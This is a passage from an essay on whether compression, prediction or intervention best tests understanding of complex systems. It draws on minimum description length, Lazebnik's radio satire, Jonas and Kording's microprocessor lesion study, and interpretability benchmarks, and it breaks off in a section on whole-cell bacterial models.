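# Compression, prediction and intervention as tests of understanding in systems biology, connectomics and AI interpretability

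## Three standards for saying that a system is understood

A mechanistic map describes a system's parts and how they act on one another. Biologists have mapped single cells with computer simulations that follow every known gene, and nervous systems with connectomes, which record neurons and the synapses between them. In AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, researchers map circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. Maps in all three fields have become very detailed. But having such a map may not amount to understanding the system, because the map can be complete and its makers still unable to say how the system works.

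Neural networks are the clearest example of this. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed when people use the network. The network computes activations as it processes each input, so they differ from one photograph to the next. Anyone who has the file of weights can read every weight and calculate every activation for a given input.

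The map of a neural network is therefore complete from the start, but it explains little about how the network works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how those weights distinguish cats from dogs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the interpretability researcher to a biologist who already knows every reaction in every cell of the body. The researcher makes no measurement errors, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any number in the network as finely as she likes. She still does not understand the system, and more measurement will not change that.

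People who claim or deny that such a system is understood usually have one of three standards in mind. *Description length* is the number of bits it takes to state something in an agreed language, and a good account by this standard is short and implies many facts. *Predictive power* is how well a map forecasts observations that its makers did not use to build it. *Intervention success* is how well a map forecasts the effect of a deliberate change to the system, such as deleting a gene or silencing a neuron. In *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) take a similar trio from recent philosophy of science: compressing information, foreseeing results qualitatively without an exact calculation, and modelling which parts depend on which. *Understanding Biology with Machine Learning*, a journal paper on the same three ideas, links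 modelling dependencies to intervention.

### Counting bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, since one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that simply contains the record. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin applies this measure to science, defining the complexity of a thing as the size of the smallest program that calculates it.

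The choice of programming language matters little, because a program in one language will run in another with a translator of fixed length. A bigger problem is that no general method exists for finding the shortest program, or even for recognising it. Chaitin (2005) explains in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that proving an N-bit program is the shortest for its output requires a mathematical theory of N bits. A reported description length is therefore an upper limit, the shortest anyone has found so far.

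Real observations also contain noise, which no short program will print. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) deals with noise by splitting the cost in two. For data D and a model M, the total is

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits that state the model and L(D | M) is the number of bits that state whatever the model leaves unexplained. Someone who follows the principle prefers the model with the smallest total, and the model compresses the data only if that total is smaller than the cost of writing the data out as they stand.

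Addition modulo 113 is a small example of how much a rule can compress a table. The result is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. With both numbers running from 0 to 112, the addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible values and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, so listing the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. If the table contains 100 misprints, it can also be described by the rule and a list of exceptions. In Python the rule is "(a+b)%113", which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits a character. Each misprint needs its position in the table (13.64 bits) and its value (6.82 bits), so all 100 take about 2,050 bits. Together, the rule and its exceptions take roughly a fortieth as many bits as the full list.

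The sum also shows when a rule stops saving bits. An exception takes three times as many bits as an ordinary entry, because it needs two numbers to give its position and one to give its value. Once about a third of the table broke the rule, the plain list would be shorter. Moving the exceptions into the rule doesn't make it a better theory, because the bits removed from L(D | M) are added to L(M). A person who noticed only that a + b equals b + a would have found a real regularity, though a shallower one than addition, and could leave out almost half of the table, which would reduce the total to about 44,000 bits.

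Prediction can also be measured by code length. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the best code based on that forecast uses −log₂ p bits to record that the event happened, so likely events take few bits and unlikely ones take many. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain that the loss reduced by training in machine learning is itself a code length, so a network that predicts better encodes its data in fewer bits. In the misprinted table, a forecaster who gives the rule's answer a probability of 99.2 per cent, and spreads the rest evenly over the other values, needs about 0.012 bits for each regular entry and 13.8 bits for each misprint. The whole table then takes some 1,520 bits, somewhat fewer than with the list of exceptions. A forecaster who has no information about the entries gives every value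 a probability of 1/113 and needs the full 87,000 bits.

Compression concerns data that one already has. A model can describe past observations briefly by exploiting accidental patterns in them, but new observations will then take longer to describe. The standard of predictive power therefore applies to observations that the model's makers did not use.

### Understanding as compression

Some writers hold that understanding depends only on description length. Chaitin, whose slogan is "comprehension is compression", traces the idea to Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that some equation passes through any finite set of points, even points scattered at random. If a law can be arbitrarily complicated, there is always a law, and the word loses its meaning. Chaitin therefore treats a theory as a program that calculates the facts. Any set of facts can be produced by a program of the same length that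 just prints them, but such a program explains nothing. A theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts it explains.

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld states the idea more carefully in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He holds that one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. His example is a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten a single step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers a few facts about how the proof goes and uses general know-how to rebuild the rest. Similarly, Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication tables up to twelve by heart, but his understanding of multiplication lies in being able to produce them by repeated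 addition.

Wilkenfeld says that not every compression counts as understanding. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, a person could memorize a quick rule for the run and learn the rest by rote without understanding the proof any better. He answers that his account concerns persons, and that people rarely find such tricks useful for rebuilding what they need. This answer is sensible, but it weakens the theory, because two descriptions of the same length can now differ in how much understanding they give. The difference depends on what a person can do with them, which nobody measures in bits. *Interpretability as Compression*, a workshop paper that applies MDL to explanations of a neural network's activations, similarly calls for a further property besides accuracy and brevity.

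Wilkenfeld's account also gives intervention a limited role. Knowing how a change in one variable affects another is usually a good way to store information, since one connection replaces many separate facts. But he denies that understanding must involve causes. Proofs involve none, and in some contexts the main thing to grasp about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is the war that followed it. This standard is too permissive for someone who wants to repair a cell or correct an AI model, because they need the causal knowledge that Wilkenfeld treats as one option among several.

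In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann replied to the whole tradition in *Why We Care About Understanding*, which compares two ways of compressing the same data. The astronomer Tycho Brahe left two decades of records of the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler advanced astronomy by compressing them into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also compress them, by rewriting them in shorthand, but would know no more about the planets than before.

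According to Queloz and Beckmann, the two differ in the model that produced the compression. In their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts fit together that is good enough to predict. We don't need to store what we can predict, so compression follows as a by-product. The stenographer also has a model, but it is a model of Brahe's notation. It can't be used to predict where Venus will be, yet it would shorten next year's catalogue too, so even a test on new data can mislead if it measures only file length. More generally, they argue that the same data can be compressed by exploiting quite different structures, so one has to ask which structure a given compression exploits.

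They write the aim of a good mental model as a variant of the MDL sum, L(D | M) + λL(M), with future data in place of D. The factor λ sets the weight given to simplicity relative to accuracy, and λ = 1 gives ordinary MDL. A physicist seeking a unifying law may set λ high, and an ethnographer studying one culture may set it low. Including λ makes explicit, as the ordinary MDL formula does not, that how much accuracy to trade for simplicity depends on what people want the model for.

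Queloz and Beckmann argue that we value understanding as a sign of whom to trust and whom to learn from. Whether someone's competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions is hard to observe directly, because we see only a small part of their past performance. It is quicker to ask them to explain the principle, or to say what would happen if things were different. Experts who must earn trust in a conversation, and teachers who must pass on what they know, are under pressure to reduce their knowledge to a few principles they can state. Systems that only have to predict are not under this pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect them to develop "opaque understanding", which combines high accuracy with a complexity that nobody can communicate. Their examples are large climate models and today's neural networks.

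The historical part of this argument is conjecture. Nobody has shown that the concept of understanding arose to pick out reliable people, and the paper argues from plausibility. The consequence for the three standards doesn't depend on that history. If a short explanation matters to us as evidence that whoever has it will cope with new cases, then its shortness is indirect evidence, and we should test the new cases directly where we can. Queloz and Beckmann call the signs of understanding fallible. The signs work because human beings, at least, find it hard to explain, predict and answer what-if questions consistently without an underlying model.

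### The ZIP objection

The interpretability researcher Jake Mendel asked why, if understanding is compression, putting a network's weights into a ZIP file does not count as understanding. ZIP compression loses no information and probably compresses the weights better than any interpretability method. The question appears in *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online forum post. In episode *41* (2025) of the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan lists Mendel as a co-author of a method that looks for short descriptions of a network's mechanisms, so the objection does not come from an opponent of the idea.

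One reply was that ZIP saves space for an uninteresting reason, which is that trained weights look much like random draws from a bell curve, and the usual computer format for numbers stores such draws wastefully. A commenter proposed testing this by compressing a trained network and a file of random numbers of the same shape, then comparing the results.

Work on saving computer memory has since produced figures that come close to that test. Language models often store a weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, seven for the digits and eight for the exponent, which gives the rough size of the number. *ZipServ* (2026) measured models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and found only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information in the exponent, which limits lossless compression to a factor of about 1.51. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, found 2.58 to 2.70 bits in the weights of another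 language model, Nemotron-H-8B, and calculated 2.545 bits for pure bell-curve noise. Noise would therefore compress slightly more than a trained network does, and nearly all of the saving comes from the number format. The figures treat each weight on its own, so they do not rule out regularities across many weights, where one would expect to find whatever the network has learned.

This fits Queloz and Beckmann's answer to the same worry. A file compressor looks for repeated strings and frequent symbols, so it is sensitive to the structure of the representation, as with the stenographer.

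Another answer, from the forum post itself, is that a compressed account should be *locally decodable*. Somebody who understands a network can answer a question about one part of it without going through everything else. To recover a single weight from a ZIP file, by contrast, one has to unpack a long stretch of it. The term comes from coding theory, where a locally decodable code lets a reader recover any one bit of a message from a few bits of the coded version, even if part of that version is corrupt.

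Such codes are expensive, and the post suggests that the expense may reveal a deep conflict between brevity and access. For a reader who may look at only two bits, *Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument* contains a proof that the coded version of an n-bit message must be longer than 2^(cn−1) bits, with

c = 1 − H(1/2 + 3δε/14)

Here δ is the fraction of corrupt bits that the code must tolerate, ε is the margin over chance by which the reader must get the answer right, and H is the entropy of a biased coin, which equals 1 when the coin is fair. Decodable codes with three looks can be less than exponentially long, although a commenter claimed otherwise. Kothari and Manohar (2023) point this out in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes*, whose theorem concerns a stricter kind of code, from which the reader can recover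 any bit of the coded version itself. Even so, the length of the best known codes with any fixed number of looks grows faster than every polynomial in the length of the message, according to *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026).

But these lengths are needed only to survive damage. When δ is zero in the formula, c is also zero, and the bound no longer imposes any constraint. Without corruption, reading any one bit of the message takes a single look at a plain copy. An explanation of a neural network does not have to remain readable after a tenth of it has been scrambled, so the exponential length requirement does not apply. A milder tradeoff still does, because cutting a file into small blocks and compressing each separately gives quick access to any block but cannot exploit patterns that run between blocks.

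Other commenters doubted that the file is the right place to look for parts. One gave the example of four weights, 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785, arranged in a square. General-purpose compression might halve their size, but a person who recognises the square as a rotation by 54 degrees (the commenter wrote 36 by mistake) can store the angle in nine bits. The saving depends on knowing that the network multiplies things by these numbers. Another commenter proposed *compositional compression* as the proper standard. This means a short account made of parts with clear interfaces, so that one can reason about one part without unpacking the rest, and the account does not become more tangled as the system grows. This seems a better standard than local decodability, since the parts may be whatever divides up the computation well, but it is much vaguer, and nobody in the discussion says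 how to measure it.

In the most useful reply, a commenter asks what one is trying to compress: the weights, the network's behaviour (the whole relation between its inputs and outputs), or the training recipe (the architecture, data and learning algorithm). In principle the recipe fixes the weights and the weights fix the behaviour, but a short description of one may be of little help with the next. The commenter compares this to a physical system that obeys a differential equation. The equation may fit on one line, while its solutions are complicated and can only be worked out step by step. The commenter holds that, for AI safety, what we need to understand is the behaviour.

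### The recipe as the only short account

The recipe for training a model can be a very short description of it. Donoway and colleagues describe a sender, Alice, who has trained a model, and a receiver, Bob, who wants an exact copy. Sending the weights may take billions of bits. If Bob already has the untrained model, the training inputs and the training algorithm, Alice can send only the correct answers to the training examples. She sends them one at a time, encoding each using the predictions of the model as trained so far. Answers to which the model assigns high probability take almost no bits. Bob repeats every training step and gets exactly the same weights, but he learns nothing from the procedure about how the model works.

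Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless argue that the recipe may be the only compact account available, for brains as well as for artificial networks. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules never to lose. In Go, nobody has found a compact set of rules for judging a position, despite centuries of trying to distil the game into books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the useful rules form a long tail, so any short list leaves out rules that still matter a great deal. Object recognition looks similar to Go. When they wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable.

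They argue that the complexity comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that a famous song has red ones, and these facts can't be derived from a general principle. A system that copes with such a world has to contain many of them. The instructions for setting up the system are far shorter. A few equations specify an artificial network's architecture, its learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces. For the brain, DNA supplies at most 6 billion bits, about 750 megabytes, and most of that is redundant or unrelated to the brain. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

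Lillicrap and Kording also consider the hope for a middle level of description, like temperature and pressure in a gas, which summarise the motion of many atoms. They doubt that the comparison holds, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and the effects of their past soon fade, whereas each neuron may be unique and may retain traces of the animal's whole life.

This is an argument about what to expect, and its evidence about trained networks is partly a report of what practitioners in 2019 felt they understood. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. An incompressible world also doesn't imply an incompressible account of the network. Even if the facts about balloons have no short summary, there could still be a short account of how a network stores such facts and looks them up. In the two-part sum, the facts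 would count toward L(D | M) and the method toward L(M). Whether trained networks can be divided this neatly is an empirical question.

The recipe only partly meets the other two standards. Someone who knows it can predict roughly how well a network of that kind will perform, but has to train and run the network to learn how it will answer a given photograph. For intervention, Lillicrap and Kording rightly say that the recipe helps people who want to alter the system by changing the data or the learning rule and retraining. But the recipe can't be used to predict what will happen if someone changes one number in the trained network.

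### Forecasting the effect of a change

A map may predict a system's behavior very well until someone intervenes, and badly afterwards. Queloz and Beckmann contrast a novice driver, who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, with a mechanic, who knows that coolant carries heat away from the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow. The driver's rule predicts trouble quite reliably, but someone with only that rule would have no reason not to try cooling the engine by pushing the needle back. The mechanic can predict that this will do nothing and that a new thermostat will help.

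The addition table shows the same gap in numbers. Imagine two machines that add modulo 113. One holds all 12,769 answers in separate memory cells and looks them up. The other adds the two inputs and takes the remainder, and it keeps the number 113 in a single cell. The nine-character rule forecasts every answer of both machines, and by description length and predictive power it is an excellent account of either. Now alter one cell in each. In the look-up machine exactly one answer changes. In the adding machine, if the stored 113 becomes 112, then 6,441 answers change, slightly more than half. A person who took the short rule for a description of the insides would be right about one machine and badly wrong about the other. (Interpretability researchers have trained small neural networks on this very task, where the question of what the network does inside is a real one.)

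Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark this difference with two senses of *faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation matches the system. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Only explanatory faithfulness gives a reason to expect the explanation to hold after someone changes part of the network.

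Forecasting the effect of a change is different from achieving a desired effect, though the two are easy to confuse. A mechanic can replace parts one after another until the engine runs cool. An engineer who dislikes a certain answer from an AI model can retrain the model on corrected examples until it stops giving that answer. Neither needs to know in advance which change will work or what else it will alter. With a hundred parts to try, one success is weak evidence of understanding. A mechanic can also forecast correctly without achieving the desired effect, as when she says that no repair will save the engine.

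Intervention success, as used here, therefore requires researchers to write down their forecasts before making the changes, including forecasts for changes that should have no effect. They can then score each forecast in bits, like any other prediction, by the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

Ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes (biologists call this a lesion or a knockout), is often too weak a test by itself, because damaging almost any heavily used part makes performance worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more before saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. Removing the information about the property must hurt the network's performance on the task. A researcher must also be able to transplant the pattern from one input to another and make the network mistake the second input for one that has the property, in a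 way she can predict. How precise her predictions must be depends on their purpose. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a far more exact one.

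## A radio and a microprocessor: biologists' methods tried on machines

Biologists relied on ablation long before anyone trained a large neural network, and some of them doubted how much it had taught them. One was Yuri Lazebnik, who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. About 10,000 papers on apoptosis appeared each year, many of them contradictory. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, suspected that something was wrong with how biologists approach problems in general. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem whose solution he already knew, so he chose a broken transistor radio. It has about a hundred parts, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

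### The radio

Lazebnik imagines biologists who know only that the box should play music. They buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and look for the damage in those that fail. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire is the only link between the rest of the radio and a long extendable metal object, which becomes the Most Important Component. But a graduate student finds a graphite object that is also required, names it the Really Important Component, and shows that the radio can play without the Most Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch whose position determines which object the radio needs.

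Anyone who knows radios will guess that the objects are two aerials for different wavebands and the switch selects the band. The story's results from removing parts are all correct, but they seem to conflict because whether the radio needs one part depends on how another is set.

Eventually the biologists have a complete catalogue of parts, a diagram of the connections and a record of what happens when each part is missing. This is enough to repair a radio with a burnt-out part. They find the part that is black and smells of burnt paint, and replace it with its red counterpart from a working radio. But the radio may instead be silent because several of its adjustable parts are out of tune. A mistuned part looks normal and connects to the same wires as before. Ten such parts with ten settings each would give ten billion combinations to try, and the removal records don't show which way to turn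 each part.

A trained repairman could fix this radio, and Lazebnik thinks this is because of the language engineers use. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with arrows. Engineers draw circuit diagrams with standard symbols and label each part with its key value, such as the capacitance of a capacitor. Two engineers will therefore read a diagram the same way, and they can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik wanted biology students to learn a formal, quantitative language like this.

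He expected his colleagues to object that cells are too complex. He answered that an approach which works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one, and that "complex" is partly a word for what one doesn't yet understand. He expected others to say that cells are fundamentally different from machines, and compared these critics to the people who were shocked, two centuries ago, when a chemist made urea without a living organism. Some would complain that biologists know too little to work like engineers, and he replied that a formal description would show them what they need to measure.

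The essay is satire, and nobody ran the experiment. Lazebnik jokes that his radio is still broken, partly because its circuit diagram is missing. This complicates his remedy, a formal language. Such a language lets people write down the value of every part, but they still have to find those values.

In the essay, the test of understanding something is whether you can fix it. Jonas and Kording (2016), in the preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, take this to mean that being able to fix something is sufficient for understanding it. That seems too generous, since the biologists can replace the burnt part just by matching colours. The mistuned radio is a better test, because nobody could repair it by trial and error in a reasonable time. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) also defines reverse engineering by intervention,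 on the grounds that simulating a system's inputs and outputs may be enough to know what it computes but not how.

### A chip with a known design

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) then carried out a version of Lazebnik's experiment on a more complicated machine. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started each game and ran it for ten seconds.

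Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other units, such as the registers, which hold one byte each, and the arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts. That unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates of a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead towards this description.

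Jonas and Kording began with the wiring, which a group called Visual6502 had mapped by dissolving the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographing the silicon through a microscope and tracing 3,510 transistors with all their connections. They ran their own algorithm on the region around three registers. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) describes the algorithm, which groups parts by their positions and connections. It separated the transistors that store a value between clock ticks from two groups that mostly invert signals, and from another that controls the traffic between the registers and a shared data line. A computer architect would recognise these groups. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and sorting transistors into groups falls far short of explaining how the chip carries out an instruction.

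The same wiring diagram was much more useful for building a simulator. Combined with the known behaviour of a single transistor, it was enough to reproduce the voltage on every wire. Anyone can find out what damaging a given transistor will do by simulating the damage. The diagram therefore makes it possible to predict the chip's behaviour extremely well, including the effects of interventions, but the person running the simulation may have no idea why a result came out as it did.

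### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording next disabled every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (The four counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, and the paper does not explain the extra one.)

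A researcher who found 186 brain cells like this might well report that each was specialised for one behaviour. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors do simple jobs that any program may need, such as helping to add two bits.

An imaginary fault in the adder shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. The chip adds two eight-bit numbers column by column, as people do on paper, and carries a one when a column overflows. If a damaged transistor stops the carry from the fourth column reaching the fifth, every sum that needs this carry comes out 16 too small. That happens for 120 of the 256 possible pairs of values for the lower four bits. If Donkey Kong's opening code depends on one of these sums and the other two games' code does not, only Donkey Kong will fail. The experimenter has then found a part that is necessary for Donkey Kong and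 for neither of the others, but its job has nothing to do with Donkey Kong, and a fourth game might need it too. The table of removals covers only three games, whereas someone who knows about the adder can say which sums will go wrong in any program.

The way Jonas and Kording lesioned the chip limits the table further. They forced a transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, rather than removing it. A transistor stuck off could have produced a different list. They counted a game as working if the chip drew its first frame, so they recorded no effect for a transistor that would have ruined the scoring a minute later. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and they note that it is extremely hard to find a task that uses only one function of a brain.

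### Listening to the chip

The remaining analyses used only recordings and involved no damage. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of what an animal sees, which gives a *tuning curve*. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had most recently displayed. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show directly helps set it. The tuning probably arises because both the activity and the brightness change from one stage of the game to the next.

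They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent did badly at predicting how many would switch at once. Recordings from neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions.

Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms that look much like brain waves, but these are by-products of the computation and reveal little about the flow of information. They also applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves the forecast of another. It recovered some true connections, such as the influence of the registers on the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence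 on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that in fact work independently.

Finally, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors and used a statistical method to summarise the activity as six signals that vary over time. Two of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they were easy to spot because the researchers had a list of 25 known signals to compare against. Someone who learned only that the chip has a clock and sometimes writes to memory would not know how it adds.

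### What they would have accepted

Jonas and Kording consider an answer satisfying if it describes the chip as a hierarchy, from transistors to gates to adders to the processor. This description is short because it reuses its parts. An eight-bit adder has 17 inputs, counting the incoming carry, so a full table of its behaviour has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 rows. The same behaviour can be described as a chain of eight identical one-bit adders, each with three inputs and a table of eight rows. The hierarchy can also be used to predict the effects of damage, as with the lost carry.

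"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" mentions a second criterion, which extends Lazebnik's repair test. Someone understands a region of the brain when she can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them well enough for an artificial part to replace it. This is demanding, and some engineers are attempting it for sensory and memory systems. Meeting the criterion still doesn't require knowing how the original part works inside, because a look-up table could replace the chip's adder without affecting the games. The same problem arises with the two machines that add modulo 113.

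Jonas and Kording already knew the microprocessor's design and judged for themselves how far each result fell short, without a numerical score. No independent team of neuroscientists tried to work out the design from the recordings. The pair's judgment is easy to accept for the lesions and the tuning curves, where the natural reading is plainly false, but more debatable for the wiring analysis, which found groups that chip architects do use.

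### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

The paper divided neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison misleading. Brains are variable, have many redundant circuits that can compensate for damage, and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip runs any program on the same hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". The brain also evolved, while a small team designed the 6502.

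Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic, has one kind of transistor and allows any experiment. Their reply is convincing about noise and size, but less so about methods that depend on large numbers of similar parts. A thermometer is very informative about a litre of gas but useless for three billiard balls, although the balls are the simpler system. Lazebnik's rule that a method should work on simple things first therefore has exceptions.

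Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested part of the objection directly in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They used an evolutionary algorithm to grow a small neural network that plays Space Invaders. Nobody designed its wiring, and its behaviour depends on its connections, with no separate program. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. They then silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time.

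Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more harm than cutting any other, yet silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including that one, did almost none. Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". An input excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 overrides the other outputs and the player freezes, but if the input is cut as well, the player recovers. The same reversal occurs in living brains, where a second lesion can partly undo the harm of the first. Neurologists call this the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats.

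To deal with such cases, Fakhar and Hilgetag damaged many parts at once and gave each part i a *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory:

φᵢ = the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over random orderings of the parts

Here S is the set of parts that come before i in an ordering, and v(S) is the network's score when only those parts work. On this measure neuron 0 was the most important, and the input that drives it had a negative value. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample. The 6502 has over six million pairs of transistors alone. A Shapley value also measures how much a part contributes without showing what it does. Fakhar and Hilgetag learned about the freezing only by later following the activity of a few neurons. Still, their network shows that removing one part at a time can mislead in a system that nobody engineered. Its connections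 stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't test Sejnowski's point about learning and recovery.

The other common complaint is that Jonas and Kording left out the better experiments. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests direct stimulation. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor until she knew how it worked, then do the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, and so on up to the adder. This would probably succeed on the chip. Checking all 131,072 input settings of an adder is easy once she knows which 17 wires to control, but it is hard to pick out those wires without already suspecting that there is an adder. Benster concedes that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of a brain are, or whether it has any.

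Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They say they could have searched for adders if a theory had predicted them. Slides for a talk on the work, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, suggest running many programs and relating the activity to individual instructions. For the rhythms and Granger causality, the suggestion is "No idea!" So the experiment is evidence against common methods as people usually use them, and it tested them on three programs that had barely started. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session, Jonas said many colleagues agreed with the criticism of every method except the one they used.

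### Systems with a known answer

Researchers can seldom check a finding about a brain against the truth, so they can keep using a flawed method for a long time because its results look reasonable. The tuning curves from the 6502 also looked reasonable, and researchers could tell they were misleading only because the chip's design was known. A method that fails such a test may still work on other kinds of system, and one that passes may fail on something larger, but a failure at least shows which false conclusions the method can produce.

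Interpretability researchers have the same problem. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers therefore build small transformers to carry out a program they have written, so they know each part's job in advance. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 such circuits to test AI agents that propose an explanation for each part and check it by ablation and similar interventions. The best agent put 79 per cent of the parts into the correct category out of five, but always guessing the most common category would have scored 44 per cent. When the agents had to describe in words what a part did, none scored above 0.59 out of 1. The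 weakest agent got 67 per cent of the categories right but scored only 0.25 for its descriptions. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two parts each.

Researchers can also test a method on a system known to contain nothing for it to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis identified regions of its brain as responding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the usual threshold for significance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove these weak correlations, but other methods give large effects on random networks. The paper proposes running every analysis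 on a randomised copy of the network as well, and counting only effects in the trained network that exceed those in the copy. For simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, this eliminated some of the findings and made the effects substantially smaller.

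## Whole-cell models: simulating every known gene of a bacterium

Ten years after Lazebnik asked biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language, a group led from Stanford used one to model an entire bacterium. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes their simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium* from birth to division. This parasite of the human urogenital tract has one of the smallest known genomes, with only 525 genes. The model includes the 401 genes whose function biologists knew or could infer from similar genes in other species, and leaves out the other 124.

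### How the simulation runs

Biologists understand some of a cell's processes in detail and others hardly at all, so no single kind of mathematics suits them all. Karr and colleagues divided the cell's work into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and built a sub-model for each. They modeled metabolism with flux-balance analysis, which calculates how fast each chemical reaction should run for the cell to grow as quickly as its supplies allow. They modeled the breakdown of RNA and proteins as random events with a fixed average rate.

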